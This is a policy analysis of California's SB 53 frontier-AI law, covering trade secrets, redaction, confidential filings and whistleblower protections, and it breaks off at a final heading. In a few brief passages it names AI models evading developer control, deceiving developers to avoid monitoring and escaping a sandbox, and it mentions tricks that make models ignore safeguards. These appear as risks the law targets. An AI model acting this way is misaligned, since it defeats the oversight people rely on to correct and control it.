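# Trade secrets, security and mandatory frontier AI disclosure in California

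## How the 2025 California report weighed disclosure against secrecy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

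Laws of this kind raise the question of whether a state can make AI companies tell the public how they handle dangers without making them give away valuable secrets or help attackers. In June 2025, between the veto and the signing, a group of academics that Newsom had convened addressed this question in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (the "California report" from here on). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that AI developers could disclose a good deal more than they did with little or no harm to competition or security. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, SB 53 was an attempt to implement the report's recommendations.

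### Trade secrets in California law

Under section 3426.1, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, information is a trade secret in California if it has economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A formula, program, method or process can qualify.

Publication destroys a trade secret because the secret's value must come from other people not knowing it. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) illustrates this. The film industry scrambled its DVDs with a system called CSS and gave manufacturers the keys under confidentiality agreements. In October 1999 a program that unscrambled them appeared online, and by late December the industry's licensing body had counted at least 118 web pages that displayed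 it or linked to it. A trial court ordered one site operator, Andrew Bunner, to stop posting the program. The appeal court found that the evidence did not justify the order because nothing showed that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it. It added that an obscure or short-lived posting might not destroy a secret if it never reached potential competitors. That exception would not protect secrets in a safety document that a company must display prominently on its own website.

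When a company gives a trade secret to a government, its legal protection depends on whether the law guarantees confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide safety data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner of a trade secret loses the property right once others have the data. But for some of the years in question, a federal statute had guaranteed confidentiality to companies that marked their submissions as trade secrets, and the government could owe them compensation if it broke that guarantee. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted when no such guarantee existed.

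Arguments about AI disclosure tend to mix up three sorts of information. Competitors already know some of it, such as the broad categories of risk on which several developers have published test results. Some is commercially secret, such as an unpublished training method. Some is security-sensitive, meaning that it would help an attacker break into a developer's systems, steal its models or misuse them. Commercial secrets and security-sensitive details overlap only partly. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, belong to both categories. A trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards may have no commercial value, and rivals may already know it because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, such tricks often work on many models. Publishing it before a fix exists could still do harm.

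### SB 1047 and the 2024 letters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model that crossed the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, and then to publish a redacted copy. Developers could have redacted the protocol only as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets as the Civil Code defines them, or information that state or federal law made confidential. The Attorney General could have seen the full text on request, and the bill exempted that text from the California Public Records Act, which lets members of the public request state documents.

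The same rules applied to a yearly report by an independent auditor, who would also have had access to unredacted material. Two outside parties, one public and one private, could therefore have read what a company redacted.

But publication was a small part of SB 1047. The bill also required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down fully, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties for a first serious violation of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Industry groups objected mostly to these duties. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill made developers guess at imaginary harms, held them responsible for what third parties did with their models, and favoured existing models over new ones. The U.S. Chamber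 of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work, and warned that they would deter small businesses from using open-source AI.

Neither group mentioned trade secrets. The U.S. Chamber even praised openly available model weights for "providing greater transparency, allowing flaws to be quickly identified and patched". The California report made a similar argument a year later.

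Other opponents led with similar complaints. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, objected that the bill regulated the technology itself rather than its high-risk uses, and that it brought high compliance costs and liability for other people's misuse. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) warned of damage to innovation, the California economy and national security. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) identified the regulation of model development as the bill's fundamental problem. The redaction clause may have made secrecy less contentious. A duty to publish may also have looked minor next to a ban on releasing certain models.

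The governor did not cite secrecy as a reason for his veto either. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

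That same month he asked three scholars to help the state find an approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and released the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

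### Why more disclosure might cost little

Section 3.4 of the California report starts with the values that people usually set against transparency: privacy, security, trade secrets, free expression and innovation. Bommasani and colleagues accept that these conflicts are real in many fields. But they "strongly" believe that AI developers have not yet reached the Pareto frontier, the point where an industry cannot get more of one good thing without giving up some of another. Their reason is that both the technology and its norms are immature. If they are right, developers could publish more while giving up little or nothing of those other values.

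The argument is sound but limited. If current practice falls short of the best achievable trade-off between disclosure and secrecy, developers can disclose some additional information without harming security or exposing trade secrets. But a legislator cannot tell from this how much more they can disclose, or whether a particular requirement stays within that limit.

The best evidence for the claim is how little developers were publishing. Before SB 53 existed, the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose first author is also Bommasani, scored 14 major developers on what they made public about their general-purpose models. The average disclosure score was 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on measures against those risks, 32 percent on the sources of training data, and 15 percent on the models' effects once in use.

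Low transparency scores show that developers left much unpublished. They are less useful for judging how much publication would harm a developer, since it may score badly out of neglect or because it is protecting commercially valuable information. Differences between companies are more informative. Developers that release their model weights were more transparent on average, especially about how they build their models, so some companies do publish what others withhold. However, a company that gives away its weights may have less reason to protect its other information.

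The group responds briefly to most of the competing values, though trade secrets and security take more work. On privacy, it says the vast majority of the information it wants contains no personal data. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, which keeps the cost of sharing down. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty against a free-speech challenge when the required statements are factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive.

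### Commercial secrets

On trade secrets, Bommasani and colleagues propose that developers publish what their competitors already know, which would do minimal harm to their competitive position. Developers can instead give the government sensitive commercial information that is hard to make public, with little risk if the government can assure them that its information security is good.

Under the legal definition, information that is generally known among rivals is not a trade secret, so publishing it cannot destroy one. But a technique can be known to some rivals without being generally known. Two leading laboratories may each have discovered the same training technique while a dozen smaller or foreign competitors have not. The technique could well still be a trade secret, and publishing it would help those competitors catch up. A developer also cannot easily find out what its rivals know.

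The proposal also does least in the area the public knows least about, which is how developers protect their model weights. The group wants more transparency there, partly because it is unclear whether leading companies use measures such as insider-threat detection. If outside experts cannot tell whether a company uses these measures, its competitors may not know either.

On the other hand, plenty of useful information has little commercial value, whether or not rivals know it. For example, the group wants the public to learn how much time outside testers had with a model before its release and whether the developer paid them. A competitor probably couldn't use that information to build a better model, but it could use a list of exclusive data suppliers. Much of the argument depends on how much of the useful information is of each type, and Section 3.4 gives no estimate.

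Disclosing trade secrets to the government instead of the public protects them only if the government can keep them safe, and the California report gives some reason to doubt that it can. Its history of internet security notes that hackers exposed sensitive information from millions of security clearances. Several people who commented on a draft of the report questioned whether California had the technical expertise to regulate AI. Officials can also lawfully release secrets unless the statute forbids it, so a confidentiality clause like the one that protected some of Monsanto's data matters as much as good computer security.

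### Details that help attackers

On security, the group argues that developers can make general facts about risks public, especially where researchers have already demonstrated the same risks in other AI systems. But anyone who finds a specific vulnerability should first tell the companies that can fix it and only later tell everyone else. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and it has long been normal for ordinary software.

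Bommasani and colleagues take this position because they reject "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Drawing on experience in computer security, they say it will not work for AI. The DVD case is consistent with their view. According to the Supreme Court of California in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the industry kept both the keys and the workings of CSS confidential, but one Norwegian obtained them by reverse engineering a single licensee's software.

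Still, the group's own proposal depends on secrecy between privately warning about a flaw and publicly disclosing it. That works only if the warning reaches someone who can repair the flaw in the meantime, and the group itself says AI still lacks the infrastructure to get a warning to all the developers and businesses that a shared vulnerability affects. It can also be hard to separate general information from specific information. A regulator would see a statement that a model's safeguards perform poorly against a certain class of attack as a general finding, but the same statement would give an attacker a useful hint.

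### Tobacco and "transparency washing"

The California report also argues that secrecy can be harmful, with tobacco as its main example. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Much of what they knew came out only through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the public and its regulators make bad decisions when only the manufacturer has the evidence about risk, and that companies may be better off disclosing early.

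The report explicitly does not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. Some commenters still thought the comparison unfair, because AI companies voluntarily publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. A more important limitation seems to be that an AI developer's risk findings reveal more about its product. A cigarette maker could have published its cancer research without revealing its blend, but publishing a test of how well a model handles virology informs the public about a danger and also shows rivals how capable the model is. The comparison therefore strongly supports publishing evidence of harm but gives much less guidance on how to do so without exposing commercially valuable information.

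Other critics worry that disclosure rules achieve too little. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for cases where companies release information but nothing else changes. The group replies that companies should disclose information to the public, so that journalists, researchers and civil society can act on it as well as officials, and that someone should plan in advance how to use it.

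This reply is reasonable, but it does not fit well with the advice on trade secrets. Information that is both important and commercially sensitive would go to the government, where those outside readers cannot see it. The U.S. Supreme Court touched on the same problem in the Monsanto case when it observed that public disclosure can act as a check on the agency that receives the data. As a partial remedy, the group proposes independent verification, in which certified outside auditors could see information withheld from the public and legal protection for whistleblowers could bring misconduct to light.

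Some commenters on the draft asked for more attention to non-public disclosure, including through redaction. The final principles contain no rule on redaction and do not specify who should check a company's claim that a passage is too sensitive to publish. SB 53 gives the first decision to developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, they may redact their own documents but must describe and justify what they remove as far as the underlying concern allows.

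## What SB 53 makes public, keeps confidential and lets companies redact

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, requires developers to publish two kinds of document. The first is a frontier AI framework, a plan for handling catastrophic risk. Only companies above the $500 million revenue line have to write one, and they must follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights.

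The other public document is a transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can be part of a system card, the longer technical document that many developers already publish at release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

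The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

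Developers send other information confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

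| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public | At or before a model's release |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES, which may pass it to other officials | Within 15 days of discovery |
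| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES staff who need to know | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Anonymised totals of incidents and employee reports | Cal OES and the Attorney General | The Legislature and the governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

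Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on public access. They found that releasing the documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Their finding does not mention trade secrets, although the exemption protects those too.

Internal-use summaries have stronger protection than incident reports. Cal OES must provide a way to submit the summaries confidentially, guard them against unauthorised access, and limit them to staff with a specific need to know. This resembles the explicit promise that protected some of Monsanto's data. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

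Otherwise, legislators are guaranteed only the yearly totals, which must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. Anonymity may be hard to preserve when the law covers so few companies. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI.

SB 53 does not require developers to publish model weights, training methods or model designs, which make up much of what they most want to keep secret. (A separate California law requires some documentation of training data.) A company would tell its customers the basic facts in a transparency report anyway. The risk of exposing secrets comes mainly from the framework and the summaries of test results, where a developer has to explain what it did in enough detail to be informative.

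### The redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f) lets developers redact the frameworks and transparency reports they publish to comply with the section, but it does not cover filings to Cal OES. Martinez (2025), in the *American University Business Law Review*, infers that developers presumably cannot redact those filings. This probably matters less than it seems to, because developers write the summaries they file and can leave out unnecessary technical details.

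Redactions must be "necessary" for one of the permitted purposes, but the law does not define the word. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) described the permitted redactions as narrow. On an ordinary reading, a developer could not black out a whole page to hide one number, or remove a test result because it was embarrassing. SB 1047 would have used the slightly looser standard of "reasonably necessary".

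SB 53 lets a developer make redactions to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. The law does not define a trade secret, so a court would probably use the Civil Code's definition. To protect public safety, a developer could redact the exact questions from a test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents, even if every rival already had the questions.

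The clause does not require developers to balance these purposes against the public's interest in knowing about a risk. If removing a passage is the only way to protect a real trade secret, the developer may remove it even when readers cannot understand the risk without it.

A developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company can usually say what a redacted number measures, but if it is hiding the existence of a project, it may be able to say little more than that it has removed a trade secret.

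### Who checks a redaction

SB 53 doesn't require an official to approve redactions, and it contains no procedure for challenging them. It also doesn't give anyone a specific right to see the unredacted text, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see it on request.

The Attorney General might still obtain the unredacted text through general investigative powers, or by demanding it as evidence in a lawsuit. The company should still have it because of the five-year rule. But officials would first need a reason to be suspicious, and the law guarantees them only the redacted document and short explanation that everyone else can read.

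Two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared it with bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois. Of the four, only California's did not let the attorney general request the unredacted text. Hattingh expected companies to claim too much as trade secrets, because the legal definition is so broad that they can often plausibly argue for secrecy, and courts usually rule on such claims only when someone sues.

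Hattingh was more concerned about lawful redactions. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that competitors could copy from the basic idea alone, it could redact the whole procedure, and outsiders would be unable to judge whether the test was any good. He proposed barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk, though they could still redact it for security reasons. He also wanted the state to be able to contest redactions, as federal officials can with trade secret claims about hazardous chemicals.

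Hattingh argued that legislators should set such a limit early. He warned that if AI companies get used to unqualified protection now, they may be able to use that expectation against stricter rules later. Some lower courts have extended the Monsanto decision to cases where the government never explicitly promised secrecy. In 2002, for example, a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish tobacco companies' ingredients, because it found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy even without such a promise.

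His case for state review seems strong, since reviewing a document in confidence does not publish it. The public-interest exception is harder to judge, because it would make more safety information public but companies might respond by writing less down.

### A constructed example

A hypothetical large developer, Alder, has to describe how it protects unreleased model weights. Alder encrypts them and requires two employees to approve every copy. It also limits the data that can leave its storage servers to 2 gigabytes an hour, so a thief would need about six weeks to take a 2-terabyte model. A detection program scans outgoing traffic for weights, using a method Alder's engineers invented. One of Alder's three data centres will not have the traffic limit until March.

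Alder could, without much risk, disclose the encryption, the two-person rule and the fact that it has a limit on outgoing data and a detection program. It could black out the exact limit on cybersecurity grounds, because a thief could use the number to plan a slower theft. It could black out the detection method as a trade secret, and perhaps also on cybersecurity grounds. Its printed note might read: "We removed the numerical limit on outgoing data because it would help an attacker plan a theft. We also removed a description of our detection method, which is a trade secret."

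The unprotected data centre is a harder case because it is the fact a reader would most want to know, but Alder has a good reason to redact it, since disclosing it would direct thieves to the weak point. Alder's note could mention a temporary gap in one of its controls, unless even that would help an attacker.

Alder could not safely redact the gap and leave in a sentence claiming that the limit protects all its weights. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but Alder would know this one was untrue.

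Alder could more simply describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting model weights in general terms, which would leave it nothing to redact or explain. The law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" those practices. Alder also has a legal reason to be vague, because a large developer can be penalized for breaking a specific commitment in its framework. An outsider who counted redactions would therefore miss much of what companies had chosen to leave out.

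### What lawyers advise

Soon after the signing, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) told clients, in a passage Martinez quotes, that developers would have to balance the new duties against the risk of disclosing sensitive intellectual property and trade secrets. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) advised legal teams to work out which parts of their protocols and test results they could safely withhold. It also warned them not to redact so much that the disclosures stopped being useful, and noted that misleading statements could now bring civil liability.

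Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The grounds include failing to publish a "compliant document", and an unnecessary redaction could arguably make a document noncompliant, though this is not explicit in the law. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, which it might willingly pay to keep a valuable secret. Bad publicity could be a stronger deterrent. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports and may not mislead the public, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for them.

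Martinez notes that a developer's documents can also contain other companies' secrets, a problem that has received less attention. Developers license data and software from suppliers and hire outside testers, often under non-disclosure agreements. The clause protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", not a supplier's. A developer might argue that it must redact a supplier's secrets to comply with trade secret law, but it is less clear that a purely contractual promise of confidentiality would justify redaction. The developer may break the contract by redacting too little or SB 53 by redacting too much.

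Non-disclosure agreements usually allow disclosures required by law. However, SB 53 also encourages some voluntary disclosures, such as transparency reports that go beyond industry best practice, and the usual exception probably would not cover those. Martinez recommends that companies rewrite their agreements to mention SB 53 specifically, and perhaps to require notice to the other party before a disclosure. This looks manageable in new contracts, but a developer may need a supplier's consent to change an existing one.

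### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly identical redaction clauses. As first signed, New York's law required developers to make unredacted protocols available to the Attorney General and a state security agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that requirement. However, it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and lets a state office consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks to it.

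The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and show it the unredacted versions of what they publish. The audit covers compliance with the section that contains the redaction clause, so it should include whether the redactions were necessary. The state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Hattingh, commenting on an earlier version of the bill, doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims. Even so, these auditors could catch plainly unjustified redactions, and a developer that uses one framework nationwide would then have reason to correct the version that Californians read.

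### What employees can tell the state

Employees who have seen the original document are best placed to spot an unjustified redaction. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting concerns, or retaliate against them for doing so. These protections apply when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

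The employee can take these concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Cal OES, journalists and the public are not on the list. A company can therefore no longer use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from showing the Attorney General evidence of a catastrophic danger, but SB 53 does not protect someone who gives the same evidence to a newspaper. The employee's report is also exempt from the Public Records Act, so the rules limit what companies can hide from the state much more than what they can hide from the public.

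As Martinez notes, federal law already makes people immune from trade secret claims when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a state official solely to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 adds protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advised employers to consider updating employee contracts and checking their contracts with service providers.

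Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, so the threat of damages in a private lawsuit probably matters more.

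The main criticism is that the rules cover too few people. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press reported that they leave out thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, outside partners and board members. Covered employees can report a danger before anyone is hurt if it meets the high threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the investigation went too far in describing employees as generally unprotected until harm has occurred.

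The Institute for Law & AI adds that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to a government agency. An engineer with no safety duties who reasonably believed that a redaction was unlawful could therefore report it, but would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no law. The term "covered employee" is also unclear. The institute thinks it could include anyone who works on information security, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

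Excluding contractors is harder to defend if the aim is to find hidden risks, because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the protections unfairly against companies, and that his group took developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. But the law protects reports made outside the company only when they go to government authorities, so extending that protection to contractors would not have required making any trade secrets public.

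## What trade groups and OpenAI objected to, and how supporters replied

CalChamber and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made the most specific complaints that SB 53 endangered secrets. They sent legislators a joint letter and said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Most of the letter was about company size, penalties and whistleblowers, but it also contained two arguments about secrecy.

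The trade groups thought it unnecessary to require large developers to send internal-use summaries to Cal OES every three months. They also warned that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" to keep the summaries from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries, and that without them the bill could make people less safe.

The bill's limits on access and its flexible schedule already dealt with part of this objection. A legal duty to protect documents doesn't stop hackers, and summaries from several leading developers in one place would be an attractive target. But the summaries don't have to include technical details that would help an attacker. Two months earlier, the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites, where a foreign adversary could have read them.

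The groups also argued that requiring developers to justify redactions protects secrets less well than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes a related argument from the Chamber of Progress that the required note on the "character and justification" of a redaction could itself reveal business strategies or vulnerabilities.

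SB 53 already lets a company redact sensitive text and keep the explanation vague where necessary. The groups' proposal would let it leave out sensitive subjects entirely. That would certainly reveal less, but the main practical difference is that readers would not know anything was missing. The company would still decide for itself what counted as a trade secret, and the Attorney General would have even less information when deciding whether to investigate. The groups have a better case when a company wants to hide a project's existence, because even a vague note could make rivals curious.

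### How the groups used the California report

The three groups claimed that the California report "warns against this level of disclosure". They quoted the report's passage on publishing general facts about risks and using coordinated disclosure for specific vulnerabilities.

The passage does not support the groups' claim. It is advice about when to tell the public about particular flaws and has no bearing on confidential summaries for a state agency. The same report also recommends giving the government sensitive commercial information that is hard to publish.

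CalChamber's coalition had used the same quotation more reasonably in July, when the bill would have required developers to publish their cybersecurity practices "in specific detail". The coalition compared this to a bank posting online where its cameras are, what protocols its guards follow and how often it empties the vault. A security practice is not a vulnerability, but describing it in enough detail can reveal where the weak points are. By September legislators had removed the phrase "specific detail". The groups thanked them for the change, then used the quotation to argue against the confidential summaries.

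They had better support when they cited the report against defining the bill's scope by company size. Bommasani and colleagues caution against such thresholds because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models.

### Objections about cost, size and state power

The joint letter's other objections had little to do with secrecy. The groups wanted the bill to cover risky models regardless of who built them, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. They wanted the bill to state clearly that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. They also thought existing whistleblower law was sufficient, called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

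The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. In July it complained mainly about vague definitions and the cost of planning for unlikely misuse, especially for startups. But few startups could afford to train a model large enough for the bill to cover. The group also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

Its secrecy argument was broader than CalChamber's. It objected to detailed transparency reports in general, arguing that attackers could exploit the weaknesses they disclosed and competitors could use the reports to catch up. Legislators later partly addressed this objection by requiring only summaries of risk assessments and their results.

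Both committee analyses list the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, as an opponent, but neither includes its reasons. According to the news report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, the head of AI policy and the chief legal officer at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said publicly that many state AI bills, including proposals in California, risked violating constitutional limits on how states can regulate interstate commerce. The firm's objection would be a reason for Congress to write the rules, and it would apply equally to a state law that exposed no secrets.

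### Why Anthropic and the sponsors supported the bill

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 although it would have preferred a federal law. In a letter the committee quoted in September, the company said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Anthropic published system cards for its models and a policy on how it evaluates and reduces risks, and it said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It also preferred disclosure requirements to the technical mandates in SB 1047.

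Anthropic's other main argument was that, without a law, companies building more powerful models could have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. If every large developer had to disclose, none could gain an advantage by disclosing less. On confidentiality, the quoted letter said only that companies would disclose their internal-use summaries confidentially. It did not discuss redactions or trade secrets.

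The argument from existing practice is a good reply to the claim that SB 53 would expose a lot of new information, at least for companies that already publish similar documents. It is weaker for information those companies had chosen not to publish. A law may also seem unnecessary if companies already publish these documents, but the competition argument gives a reason for one.

Some evidence suggests the worry about backsliding was justified. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 on an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its policy, but a large developer must publish and explain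 any material change to its framework.

Equal disclosure also protects companies only from competitors that the law covers. A smaller developer, or a foreign one that ignores California law, can read its rivals' frameworks without publishing its own. This is a more serious version of the trade groups' complaint about company size, but it matters only if the frameworks contain something worth copying.

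The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In a July letter with other supporters, the Secure AI Project argued that the bill turned the California report's main recommendations into law. It pointed out that developers themselves warned of serious risks but had no duty to tell the public how they managed them. It said the bill did not specify which technical standards companies had to use, and required little compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily.

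State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, responded more directly to the concern about secrets. In a statement in the September analysis, he said developers would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property".

### What changed between July and September 2025

SB 53 did not originally require developers to publish safety documents. Wiener announced that requirement on 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly privacy committee strengthened the bill a week later, but legislators narrowed it in late August and again on 5 September.

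| Subject | After the July committee amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summaries sent confidentially to Cal OES |
| Published safety plan | Had to describe each topic "in specific detail" | Has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Outside testers | Developers had to publish how much access testers had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could say | Developers publish the extent of testers' involvement |
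| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Contractors working on catastrophic risk | Had whistleblower protection | Have none under SB 53 |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable to the state | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it caused death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
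| Maximum fine | $10 million, for repeating the most serious violations | $1 million per violation |

The committee wrote that legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". Who obtained which change is less clear. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said in mid-September that he could not recall many of the details.

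Making the internal-use assessments confidential and requiring less detail in the safety plan both clearly reduced the risk of exposing secrets. Most of the other cuts are hard to justify as protection for secrets. The details of outside testers' access, which the California report wanted companies to publish, would have been of little use to competitors. Developers would have reported stolen model weights to the Attorney General, and those reports would have been exempt from the Public Records Act. Under the final text, if a foreign government stole a developer's weights, its most valuable secret, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state unless someone was hurt.

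The loss of the audits matters more for secrecy. Auditors would have had access to everything a developer produced to comply with the law, presumably including the unredacted versions of its public documents. They would also have had to point out where the safety plan was too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had followed it. That would have discouraged developers from writing vaguely to avoid redactions.

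There were reasonable arguments against the audits. An auditor is one more outsider who could leak a secret, and people who commented on a draft of the California report had described AI auditing as immature. The 2030 start date was meant to give the field time to develop. In July the committee had compared developers that assess only themselves to students who grade their own exams.

Legislators excluded contractors, which went further than CalChamber's coalition had asked in July. The coalition had objected to the bill classifying contractors as employees and suggested the term "covered person" for both groups instead. Separately, it worried that people could abuse the whistleblower rules in ways that harmed a developer's trade secrets.

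Several critics thought the cuts went too far. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened all of the bill's main provisions to some degree. It cited permission to redact trade secrets as an example, although the July version already had an almost identical clause. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the requirement that companies let employees report concerns internally and inform them of their rights, but thought the protections fell short overall.

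### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

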